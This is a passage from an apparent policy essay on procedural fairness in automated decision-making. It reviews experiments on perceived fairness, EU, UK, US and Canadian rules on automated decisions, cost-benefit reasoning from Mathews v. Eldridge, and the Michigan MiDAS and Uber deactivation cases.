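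The penalty is also far from universal. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review several studies in which people preferred the machine. Students in one survey thought an algorithm was fairer than a human committee for deciding university admissions. In another study, black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the city's officers were black. People may judge the machine against the particular humans they would otherwise face.

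Studies of partial human involvement seem to contradict each other. In the loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that human oversight made the procedure seem fairer, and a further statistical test moderately favoured no effect. But Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that human involvement made a large difference. They studied a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on one proposed in Amsterdam. After interviewing 21 people who let out their homes, they surveyed 223 others. Some read that the system sent warning letters by itself, and others read that a civil servant looked at its output and decided whether to send one.

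Participants rated the version with the civil servant as more able, more benevolent and more honest. The difference between the versions explained 18 to 32 percent of the variation in those ratings, a very large effect for this kind of research. Perceived fairness was also about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. But the average rating for benevolence was below the midpoint in both versions.

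The most likely reason for the conflict is that the humans had different jobs. In Kim's study, a bank employee checked a decision only when the system's confidence was low, so no human would have looked at most applicants' cases. The civil servant made every decision. Yurrita and colleagues offer this explanation, and it fits the ranking that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Respondents to the rental survey answered questions about the decision-maker's character before questions about fairness, which may have drawn their attention to whether a person was involved at all.

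### Appeals, audits and notices

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, compared the safeguards that companies and legislators most often propose. They ran nine surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, each with 384 to 538 participants. Participants rated 20 to 30 short descriptions of automated decisions by companies, ranging from song recommendations to hiring. They used a slider to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate", and their answers were scored from −100 to +100.

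In the survey that described the decision and a safeguard but not the outcome, offering an appeal to a review board scored 4.5 points higher than only notifying people that a computer had decided. An annual independent audit scored 3.0 points lower than notice, oversight by a professional 6.5 points lower, and an impact assessment, which studies the system's effects on fairness and privacy, 6.6 points lower. In another survey that also gave the outcome, an appeal scored 8.3 points higher than notice and audits scored slightly higher, while impact assessments still scored lower.

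Martin and Waldman conclude that only an appeal makes automated decisions seem more legitimate. Their evidence on notice is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they used notice as the baseline for measuring the other safeguards. Comparing notice with no safeguard means comparing different surveys with different participants. The same problem affects their most striking result, that an appeal raised the average rating of an unfavourable decision from −4 to 18. The −4 comes from a survey that mentioned no safeguards, so some of the rise may come from mentioning any safeguard, or from differences between the two groups of participants.

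Yurrita and colleagues found further support for appeals in Kim's case. They told one group of participants that Kim could not contest the decision, another that Kim could send new information for the same system to reconsider, and a third that a new human reviewer would look at the original information. Participants thought the procedure was much fairer with either kind of appeal than with none, and didn't clearly prefer one kind to the other.

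Part of that result is true almost by definition, because one of the seven questions on procedural fairness was about whether Kim could get the decision corrected. The answers to that question moved far more than the others. Participants noticed that Kim could appeal but still thought Kim had little voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to be heard at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several designs for appealing against social media moderation, and none of them made the process seem fairer.

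| Safeguard | What it changed | Where the evidence conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Procedural fairness rose by about 0.3 points out of 7, before human and AI judges alike (Chen and colleagues) | No direct conflict among these studies, but the AI hearing was imaginary |
| Reasons or explanation | Overall fairness rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points with reasons about the case (Henning and Langenbach); understandable reasoning raised procedural fairness by 0.3 (Chen and colleagues) | In the loan case, the main gain was in how well informed Kim seemed (Yurrita and colleagues); Lee and colleagues found mixed effects |
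| Human involvement | A human who always did a separate analysis added 0.56 points to procedural fairness, compared with a machine alone (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach); large gains when a civil servant decided (Yurrita and colleagues) | No effect when a human checked only uncertain cases (Yurrita and colleagues); a professional overseer did worse than notice in one survey and about the same in another (Martin and Waldman) |
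| Appeal | Legitimacy rose by 4.5 to 8.3 points on a 200-point scale, compared with notice (Martin and Waldman); a large gain in procedural fairness (Yurrita and colleagues) | No gain in fairness from any appeal design tested by Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Audit | Between 3 points worse and 3 points better than notice (Martin and Waldman) | The sign changed between surveys |
| Impact assessment | 4.6 to 6.6 points worse than notice (Martin and Waldman) | No clear difference from notice when the decision rested partly on race or the day of the week |

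### Winning, losing and the grounds of the decision

In the survey by Martin and Waldman that gave outcomes but no safeguards, an unfavourable outcome lowered ratings by 44 points, about five times the largest advantage of an appeal over notice. An appeal made no clear difference to ratings of favourable decisions, perhaps because people see little need to appeal against them.

In 2020, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu reported a more troubling version of this effect. They told online workers that an algorithm had decided whether they qualified for a more valuable status on the platform. The workers thought the algorithm was fairer when it decided in their favour, and the outcome influenced their judgment more than learning that the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. A company that surveys only its successful applicants is therefore likely to overestimate how fair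 applicants in general consider its process.

But people don't accept every process that gives them a good result. When Martin and Waldman told some participants that a decision rested partly on race, the average rating of favourable decisions fell from 33 to −34, well below the −4 for unfavourable decisions with no mention of race. Adding an appeal raised the rating of favourable, race-based decisions only to −25. Basing a decision partly on the day of the week also lowered ratings substantially.

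These participants cared most about what the decision was based on, then about who won, and least about the available safeguards. That ranking is sensible, since an appeal against a race-based rule is a poor substitute for getting rid of the rule. It also shows that contrasting "process" with "outcome" is misleading, because there are more than two things to weigh. The facts and rules behind a decision are part of how it was made, and they produced some of the largest effects in the literature.

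The word "legitimate" creates a further difficulty, because many participants probably used it to rate how well the software had done its job, which has little to do with rightful authority. An unfavourable outcome lowered ratings by about 60 points in trivial decisions about advertisements and songs, but by about 27 in decisions about jobs and insurance claims, even though a poorly chosen song violates nobody's rights. The German participants' ratings of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment also had a correlation of 0.88, so they drew little distinction between the two.

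### Spectators and real losers

Almost everyone in the AI experiments was judging an unfavorable decision about someone else. Participants in the loan study typically spent less than eight minutes on it, and none of them needed the loan. Yurrita and colleagues reasonably used an invented applicant to keep people's feelings about winning or losing from hiding the effects of the safeguards. But a person whom a bank has just turned down has those feelings, so the experiments may overstate how much a good explanation would comfort her. They could also understate the effect of a hearing, since it is hard to feel a fictional applicant's frustration at being ignored.

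One defense of these experiments is that invented cases allow random assignment, whereas real applicants who receive hearings differ from those who don't, often because they have stronger claims or better lawyers. The earlier research also included people with something at stake, such as the Chicago residents who told Tyler about their own dealings with the police. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants which procedures they would want for themselves and which for the public, and found no apparent difference. That helps a little, but the participants were still only imagining being affected. The experiments are good evidence about which safeguards people notice and approve of, but much weaker evidence about how large the effects would be in an actual benefits office.

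Chen and colleagues warn that AI judges might weaken compliance with the law, on the assumption that people obey authorities they think fair. But they and the other AI experimenters described here measured opinions, not compliance. The assumption therefore depends on older research about human authorities, and the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that this research had mostly shown a correlation. People who respect the law may both obey it and think well of the police. Officers may also be more polite to people who cause no trouble. In either case, making the procedure fairer might not make anyone more obedient.

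Field experiments can separate these possibilities, but their results are mixed. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues had police use a courteous script at randomly chosen roadside breath tests, and drivers who heard it thought better of the police. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' trust and satisfaction were lower than in the comparison areas. David Weisburd and colleagues trained police officers in three American cities to treat people more fairly. Recorded crime fell by 14 percent relative to areas with untrained officers, but residents' views of police legitimacy didn't clearly improve. The American result supports treating people fairly, but it fits poorly with the theory that people behave better because they see the police as more legitimate.

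So these studies don't settle whether a benefits claimant who thinks an algorithm is unfair will start breaking the rules. She might also do something that none of them measured, such as giving up on a benefit she is entitled to.

### Manufactured acceptance

In a 2005 review of research on procedural justice, Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword. If people accept bad results more readily after a pleasant procedure, an institution can gain their acceptance without improving the results. For example, it can let people speak, which costs less than paying them what they are owed.

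The experiments give this worry some support. Lind, Kanfer and Earley made a procedure seem fairer by listening to students when it was too late to affect the outcome. Henning and Langenbach did the same by citing "applicable regulations". Participants couldn't check even their more useful reasons, so if the daycare office had invented the shortage of places, an identical letter would presumably have earned the same rating.

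Language models make this kind of deception easier, because an office no longer needs a clerk to write each claimant a considerate letter about her case. A specific, personal explanation is the most effective way to make an automated decision seem fair, and it is now easy to fake.

One reply is that being heard can be good in itself, even when it changes nothing. A manager who says the target is final and then listens to complaints hasn't deceived anyone. An institution deceives people when it presents a hearing as a chance to change the decision but has no intention of changing it.

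Another reply is that people are not so easy to fool. Reasons about the individual case usually work better than empty ones, and participants in the loan study thought Kim had little influence even with an appeal. Fake procedures may also stop working once people compare their experiences. In a 1979 experiment by Robert Folger and colleagues, having a say could make people more resentful of a bad result if they learned that someone else also thought it unfair. Claimants who discover that they all received the same "personal" explanation might react the same way. This offers some protection, but only if claimants find each other, and most people who lose a claim have no contact with others who did.

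Perceived fairness is still useful evidence. If claimants consistently say that nobody listened to them, an office has good reason to check whether anyone did. Surveys can also show that a safeguard is failing because people don't know it exists or can't understand it. And in a democracy, what people want from public procedures should have some influence on how they are designed.

However, people can give high ratings to a deceptive procedure, so such ratings can't show that a decision was rightful. A safeguard can also be useful despite low ratings. An office that chose its safeguards by the scores in Martin and Waldman would prefer notices to impact assessments, even though an assessment is much more likely to reveal that a system is using race, which the same participants objected to most.

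## Deciding which decisions need protections, and how much

An organisation can't hold a hearing for everyone its software turns away. A shop's system may withhold a discount code from thousands of customers in an hour, and few would want to argue about it. Someone has to determine which decisions need protections, and how much process those decisions need.

In *Goldberg*, the Court weighed what the recipients stood to lose against the government's interest in saving money and administrative effort. Under laws written for automated systems, protections also depend on what is at stake for the person, but usually on how far the machine determines the result as well. This second condition is sensible because software can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices, but it also creates a loophole. A benefits office could avoid the protections by putting an employee at the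 end of an automated process and saying that the employee decides, even though a food stamp claimant would still stand to lose just as much.

### How high the stakes must be

The GDPR sets a general standard in Article 22, which covers decisions with a legal effect, such as cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit, and decisions that affect someone "similarly significantly". The second criterion is harder to apply. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the regulation's preamble gives only two examples: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

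California and Colorado instead list the kinds of decision they cover. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and Colorado adds insurance, essential government services and public benefits. California's rules cover the "provision or denial" of a service, while Colorado's also cover prices and other terms that are likely to put the service out of reach. Suppose a lender offers one borrower a loan at 8 percent and another at 30 percent. Colorado's rules could cover the second offer if the borrower effectively can't afford that rate, but it is doubtful whether California's would.

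With a list of covered decisions, a company knows in advance whether it has to comply, but a harmful decision may not be on the list. A general standard has no such gaps, but companies and applicants may have to wait years for a court to explain what it means.

Canada's federal government grades automated decisions by their impact instead of sorting them into covered and uncovered. Under its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), a department must complete a questionnaire before it starts using a system, and the resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, where the effects on people are slight, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and permanent. Duties such as explanation and outside review become stricter as the level rises. A system may decide by itself at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision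 at Levels III and IV.

### How much of the decision the machine must make

A hypothetical bank officer decides 1,000 loan applications a year. A credit bureau supplies a score for each applicant, and her decision matches the score in 990 cases. She can open each applicant's file and has the authority to disagree with the score.

We can't tell from her rate of agreement with the score whether she reads every file carefully and finds that the score is usually right, or just accepts it after a glance.

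| Rule | What the machine must do | What must be at stake | The bank officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Decide "solely" by automated means, or produce a score on which another organisation "draws strongly" | A legal or similarly significant effect | Covered if her review is a token one; the bureau's scoring is probably covered anyway |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D, since February 2026 | Decide without meaningful human involvement | A legal or similarly significant effect | Covered only if her involvement isn't meaningful |
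| California, from January 2027 | "Substantially replace" human decision-making | Provision or denial of services in five listed areas | Not covered if she understands and analyses the score and other relevant information, and can change the result |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | "Materially influence" the decision | Access, and some prices and terms, in a longer list of areas | Probably covered |
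| Canada: federal directive, since 2019 | Assist or replace a federal official's judgment | Any administrative decision, with duties graded by impact | Not covered at a private bank; covered if she did the same job for a federal department |

A human made all 1,000 of the bank's decisions, but they may still count as "solely" automated under Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so decisions that the officer merely clicks through remain within Article 22.

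The EU's Court of Justice widened the article further in its judgment of 7 December 2023 on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and OQ asked the bureau how it had calculated the applicant's credit score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

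The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap. The bureau would owe the applicant nothing because it hadn't refused the loan, and the lender usually couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

An officer who agrees with the score 99 percent of the time looks a lot like someone drawing strongly on it, so the bureau in the example probably has duties under Article 22 even if the officer is conscientious. The judgment fits less well if the bank calculates its own score. The same organisation then produces the score and makes the decision, and whether Article 22 applies depends on whether the officer's review was real.

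The United Kingdom wrote the requirement of meaningful involvement into its statute. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes credit scoring, so the officer's reliance on a score counts against the bank. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it. The rules for covered decisions are also less strict than in the EU. A British bank may automate most significant decisions as long as it tells applicants about the decisions, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

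California's rules don't cover the bank's system if the officer can interpret the score, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. It doesn't matter how often she agrees with the score. Many lenders will be outside the rules anyway, because the rules don't apply to businesses below certain size and data-use thresholds, and California's privacy statute exempts information already covered by federal financial privacy law.

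### Who has to prove that the human mattered

When a bank refuses an applicant, she can't see whether the officer read her file. If her right to protections depends on how much attention the officer paid, she will find it hard to claim them, even when the law entitles her to them.

Colorado's regulators have proposed a way to address this problem. Under the state's statute, a system materially influences a decision if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Draft rules published in October 2026 would create a presumption of material influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. The presumption would cover the officer's 990 matching decisions. The bank could rebut it, for example with evidence that she had independently reviewed substantial information.

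Business groups object to this presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that it confuses correlation with causation, because a trained officer who reaches the right answer independently will often agree with an accurate system. In the Chamber's view, the rule would therefore penalise accuracy and give companies less reason to pay for human review.

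That objection is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But the bank knows how its officers work and can keep records, while the applicant has only a refusal letter, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the bank. The second half of the objection is less persuasive, because careful review is one of the ways the bank can rebut the presumption under the draft.

Crenshaw also wants Colorado to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as eligibility thresholds and "if-then" rules, because they involve no discretion. This would be a mistake for public benefits, because software with a miscoded ninety-day limit can leave a homeless woman without the food stamps she is owed, even though it involves no discretion.

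Consumer groups, by contrast, have criticised the draft as too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the regulators that many of the rules would still let companies avoid responsibility for harm.

### Europe's plan to amend Article 22

The EU is also considering changing when its own protections apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. It would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that organisations may make such decisions under listed conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

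The change may matter less than it sounds, since the conditions are still contract, legal authorisation and consent. A ban with three exceptions allows much the same decisions as a permission limited to three cases. Courts could still decide doubtful cases differently under the two wordings, because a judge is likely to read an exception to a right narrowly.

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is "necessary" for a contract, and data protection authorities have taken this to exclude cases where a less intrusive method would work just as well. The Commission's second proposal, which matters more in practice, would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary even when a human could have made it.

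The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the first change and accepted the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A June draft of the Council's negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It also kept the point about contracts and added that an organisation should choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated systems.

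Ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's summary of the agreement, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but not automated decisions. The June draft is therefore good evidence of where the Council was heading on Article 22, but the final wording may differ.

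None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that talks can't start until the European Parliament adopts a position, and that the proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments there. The talks had not begun by 23 November, according to Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, hoped Parliament would be ready in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, expected it to miss the often-mentioned February date.

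If the contract change passes, the bank could remove its officer and decide by score alone with less legal risk. Some applicants might be better off, because a bank that openly automates a refusal has to offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Now, when a distracted officer refuses a loan, the bank can claim that a human decided and that Article 22 doesn't apply.

### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

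Once a decision qualifies for protection, someone still has to choose between a letter, a phone call and a full hearing. American courts choose using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability appeared to have ended. The agency gave its reasons and invited him to send more information. He replied in writing, disputing one description of his condition, but the agency stood by its finding and his benefits stopped. He could have a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to one before the benefits ended.

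The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. It said that courts should weigh three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

On the first factor, the Court thought that disability recipients usually needed their payments less than welfare recipients did, because people didn't have to be poor to qualify for disability benefits. On the second, it thought disability cases, which relied on medical reports, could be decided more reliably on paper than welfare cases, which could involve disputes about conduct and credibility. On the third, it expected hearings to be expensive, partly because the government would have to keep paying ineligible people until their hearings ended.

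The justices did no arithmetic, and they warned that "bare statistics" rarely measure fairness well. But the factors fit easily into a cost-benefit calculation, and doing one shows how the test works.

Suppose an agency ends 10,000 people's benefits each year and is deciding whether to give everyone a hearing before payments stop. A wrongful termination costs the person $4,000, and a hearing costs the agency $150.

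| | Hearings cut wrongful terminations from 8% to 3% | Hearings cut wrongful terminations from 5% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors prevented | 500 | 100 |
| Losses avoided | $2.0 million | $0.4 million |
| Cost of 10,000 hearings | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Net result | Gain of $0.5 million | Loss of $1.1 million |

The hearing passes in the first case and fails in the second. In general, if *L* is the loss from an error, *C* is the cost of a hearing, and *p* and *q* are the error rates without and with hearings, hearings are worthwhile only if

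*L* × (*p* − *q*) > *C*.

With these figures, hearings have to reduce the error rate by more than 3.75 percentage points.

### Why accurate systems weaken the case for hearings

If the agency buys a system that wrongly ends benefits in only 3 percent of cases, even hearings that caught every mistake would prevent only $1.2 million in losses and would cost $1.5 million. Under the test, no one would then get a prior hearing, including the 300 people a year who wrongly lose their benefits. Each of them loses as much as before, and has a weaker claim to a hearing only because the system makes fewer mistakes in other people's cases.

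Here the hearings fail the test even though they do no damage, unlike in Huq's problem, described earlier, where reviewers turn correct decisions into wrong ones.

Better technology can also strengthen the case for hearings by making them cheaper. If software that organises the file and drafts the questions cuts the cost of a hearing from $150 to $30, the hearings in the second column cost $0.3 million in total and pass. They would fail if the cheaper hearings prevented only 70 errors instead of 100, since they would then avoid only $0.28 million in losses.

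The agency can also save money by holding hearings only for people who ask. If 2,000 of the 10,000 ask, and their hearings prevent the same 100 errors, the cost at $150 each is again $0.3 million, so the hearings pass without any new technology. This works only if the people with good cases are the ones who ask, and a claimant who has just lost her home may not open the letter offering a hearing. Still, the agency shouldn't reject hearings just because it can't afford one for everyone.

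### What the test leaves out

Jerry Mashaw, who argued that people need a chance to explain themselves, criticised the test in the year the Court announced it. Its three factors measure a hearing's value in avoiding mistakes but not the respect it shows. One could try to fix this by assigning a dollar value to respect. In the second column of the table, the hearings would then pass if being heard were worth more than $110 to each person.

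That figure isn't obviously too high, but putting a price on respect suggests that an agency may ignore people whenever listening to them becomes expensive enough. A better fix is to exempt some protections from the calculation. Notice and a short statement of reasons cost little, and the argument from respect supports them even when a decision is correct. An agency could provide both in every case that meets the trigger, and use the three factors only to decide on expensive additions such as oral hearings.

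The value of the loss is also open to dispute. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, the family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, so he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay doesn't undo that. If a wrongful termination costs a family more than $15,000 instead of $4,000, the hearings in the second column pass.

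An average error rate can also hide errors that cluster in one group. The Court said that procedural rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". But suppose the system with a 3 percent error rate makes half of its 300 mistakes among 500 seasonal workers, whose irregular pay it misreads. Their error rate is 30 percent, while everyone else's is about 1.6 percent. If hearings halved the errors, holding them for everyone would cost $1.5 million and avoid $0.6 million in losses. Holding them only for the seasonal workers would cost $75,000 and avoid $300,000 in losses.

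So the same hearing can be a waste of money on average but well worth its cost for the people who need it. The three factors don't prevent a court from treating the seasonal workers as a separate class. But the agency has to know that the cluster exists, and the overall error rate won't reveal it.

The agency also supplies most of the figures, and it has an interest in what they show. In *Eldridge*, the two sides put forward reversal rates ranging from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent. The lower figure was an overall rate, while the higher one covered only decisions that claimants had kept appealing after a first reconsideration. Neither measured how often the agency was wrong, because reversals don't include the agency's mistakes in cases where people gave up, and people who appeal often have unusually strong cases.

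An independent audit would help, but a small one may not be precise enough to show whether hearings are worth their cost. If auditors recheck 400 randomly chosen terminations and find 20 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3 and 7.5 percent. In the example, a good hearing could pay for itself at 7.5 percent, but no hearing could at 3 percent. The audit also can't show how many of the errors a hearing would have prevented. To learn that, the agency could give hearings to a random sample of claimants and compare their results with those of other claimants.

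Canada's graded levels avoid this arithmetic but involve a similar conflict of interest, because each department answers the questionnaire about its own system and gets lighter duties if it understates the impact. The directive partly guards against this by requiring departments to publish their answers and outside experts to review systems at Level II and above.

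## Telling people that an automated system is used

Hearings and appeals help only people who know there is something to challenge. Notice means telling the affected person that a decision is coming or has been made, that an automated system is involved, and what she can do about it. Notice doesn't help her if it never reaches her or if she can't understand it.

Lawyers, journalists and auditors can learn from a public record that a system exists before anyone complains about it. Telling a person before the system is used gives her time to opt out, correct her data or apply elsewhere. After an adverse decision, she needs notice to challenge it. The public record and the two notices should contain different information because they serve different purposes.

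| | Public record | Notice before use | Notice after an adverse decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The kinds of decision the system affects | The decision the organisation is about to make | The result for this person and the date it takes effect |
| System's role | Whether it decides or advises, and which office is responsible | The same, plus what a human will do | What the system produced in her case and what a human did with it |
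| Data | Kinds and sources | Kinds and sources, in time to correct mistakes | The facts about her that counted |
| Deadline | When use began and last changed | Last day to opt out or send information | Last day to ask for correction or review |
| Route | A contact for questions | How to opt out or correct data | How to reach a reviewer online, by phone or by post |

### Registers and privacy policies

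Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public algorithm registers in 2020. Their entries describe in ordinary language what a system does, which data it uses and how people supervise it. The Dutch government opened a national register in 2022.

A register's usefulness depends on what officials enter in it. Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. That November, the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since the standard became mandatory, although departments later published dozens of records. A nearly empty register can mislead readers, who may conclude that an agency has no systems when it has failed to list them.

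Australia is relying on privacy policies instead. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must say in these policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making them. They must list the kinds of information used and the kinds of decision involved. The duty covers decision support as well as solely automated decisions, and simple software as well as AI. It creates a public record spread across thousands of websites, but doesn't require an organisation to tell a rejected tenant that a program helped reject her.

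### California's long notice and Colorado's short one

Suppose a woman applies to rent an apartment, and the landlord's software screens her application. If California's rules apply, she gets most of the explanation before the decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the landlord must give her a prominent notice no later than when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must cover:

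- the categories of personal information that affect the software's output
- what kind of output it produces, how the landlord uses it, and whether it is the only factor
- what any human does
- her rights to opt out and to get information about the system, and the ban on retaliating against her for using them
- how the landlord would decide if she opted out.

A business that relies on an exception to California's opt-out requirement must instead explain how to appeal to a human reviewer, according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*. The National Law Review noted that the state's final regulations dropped an earlier requirement to provide the logic used. After the decision, an applicant can find out how the system processed her information and what it produced only if she asks.

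Colorado reverses this order. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the first notice need only tell her that the landlord uses such a system and how to learn more. A prominent link or sign near the point of application is enough. If the landlord then turns her down, it must send her a fuller disclosure within thirty days, even if she doesn't ask. The disclosure must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, tell her how to request details about the system and her data, and explain her rights to correction and human review.

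The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows what the second notice might look like, though officials have since revised this August draft. A landlord could write that it "was unable to approve your application to rent 123 Main Street". It would have to give specific reasons, and citing its internal policies would not be specific enough. If a score was a principal reason, the landlord would have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

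People are more likely to read an explanation after a decision goes against them, which favours Colorado's order. But an opt-out is useless after the decision, so anyone who has one needs California's details beforehand. A landlord could sensibly combine the two by briefly explaining the opt-out at the start and automatically sending the facts after a refusal.

Colorado's thirty days are also too long for some decisions. A rejected rental applicant may get the letter after another tenant has moved in. Under the August draft, an organisation that cuts an energy subsidy would have to state when the cut takes effect, but that date could already have passed. Because Colorado's disclosure can come after the decision takes effect, it is no substitute for the notice that the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* had a right to before their payments stopped.

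California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), but gave businesses already using such systems another year to comply. Colorado's timetable is tighter. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* shows that the legislation became law in May 2026 and the public hearing on the detailed rules took place only on 26 October. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The Attorney General's office has offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw's complaint is fair about details such as the wording of letters, but businesses have known since May that they would have to send the letters.

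### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with other records, including wage reports from employers, and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud.

Some of the discrepancies came from how the software calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over all thirteen weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other six. Her wages would average $500 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $500 in each week for which she truthfully reported earning nothing.

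MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire and gave her ten days to answer. It asked whether she had intentionally provided false information, but claimants later alleged in court that it didn't explain why the agency suspected them. The questionnaire often went to the claimant's account on the agency's website, and many of the accused had no reason to log in because they had stopped claiming benefits months or years before. Some letters went to old addresses.

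If a claimant didn't reply in time, the system treated her silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. She then had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. On $1,800 of benefits, she could owe as much as $9,000 before interest. If she also missed the thirty-day deadline to appeal, the agency could take the money from her wages or tax refunds.

Silence is poor evidence of guilt when many people never see the accusation. Suppose the agency accuses 1,000 people, half of them guilty, and 60 percent of each group never see the message. Suppose also that every innocent person who sees it replies, and no guilty person does. Then 500 guilty and 300 innocent people are silent, so treating silence as fraud is wrong in 37.5 percent of these cases. These assumptions favor the agency, since some innocent people will read a confusing questionnaire and put it aside.

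The actual results were much worse. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made without human involvement, and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93 percent. A broader review of about 40,000 automated findings put the error rate at 85 percent. The rate was still 44 percent for findings in which staff had played some part. These percentages are shares of the fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims.

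Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year and agreed in a 2017 settlement to review past cases. In a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that claimants had sued too late because the deadline ran from the date of its notices. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the deadline ran from when the agency took their property. In 2022 the court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and Michigan agreed to pay $20 million later that year.

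MiDAS sent notices, but a usable one would have named the employer, the weeks and the wages in dispute, and let the recipient reply by phone or post. The woman in the example could then have answered in one sentence. The agency should also have tried a second way of reaching people and treated silence as a reason to check the claim.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions that cut drivers off from work. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to 171 French drivers who complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. The French regulator, CNIL, received their complaint in 2020, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026). The complaint went to the Dutch authority because Uber's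 European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

The decision covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software checked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them, and temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged. The authority found that the software also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

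The authority found that Uber had breached the GDPR by making solely automated decisions that Article 22 prohibited and by not telling drivers enough about them. Article 13 requires organisations to give people certain information when collecting their data, including, for automated decisions covered by Article 22, meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, takes the decision to mean that a message telling a driver that his account is blocked does not satisfy that duty.

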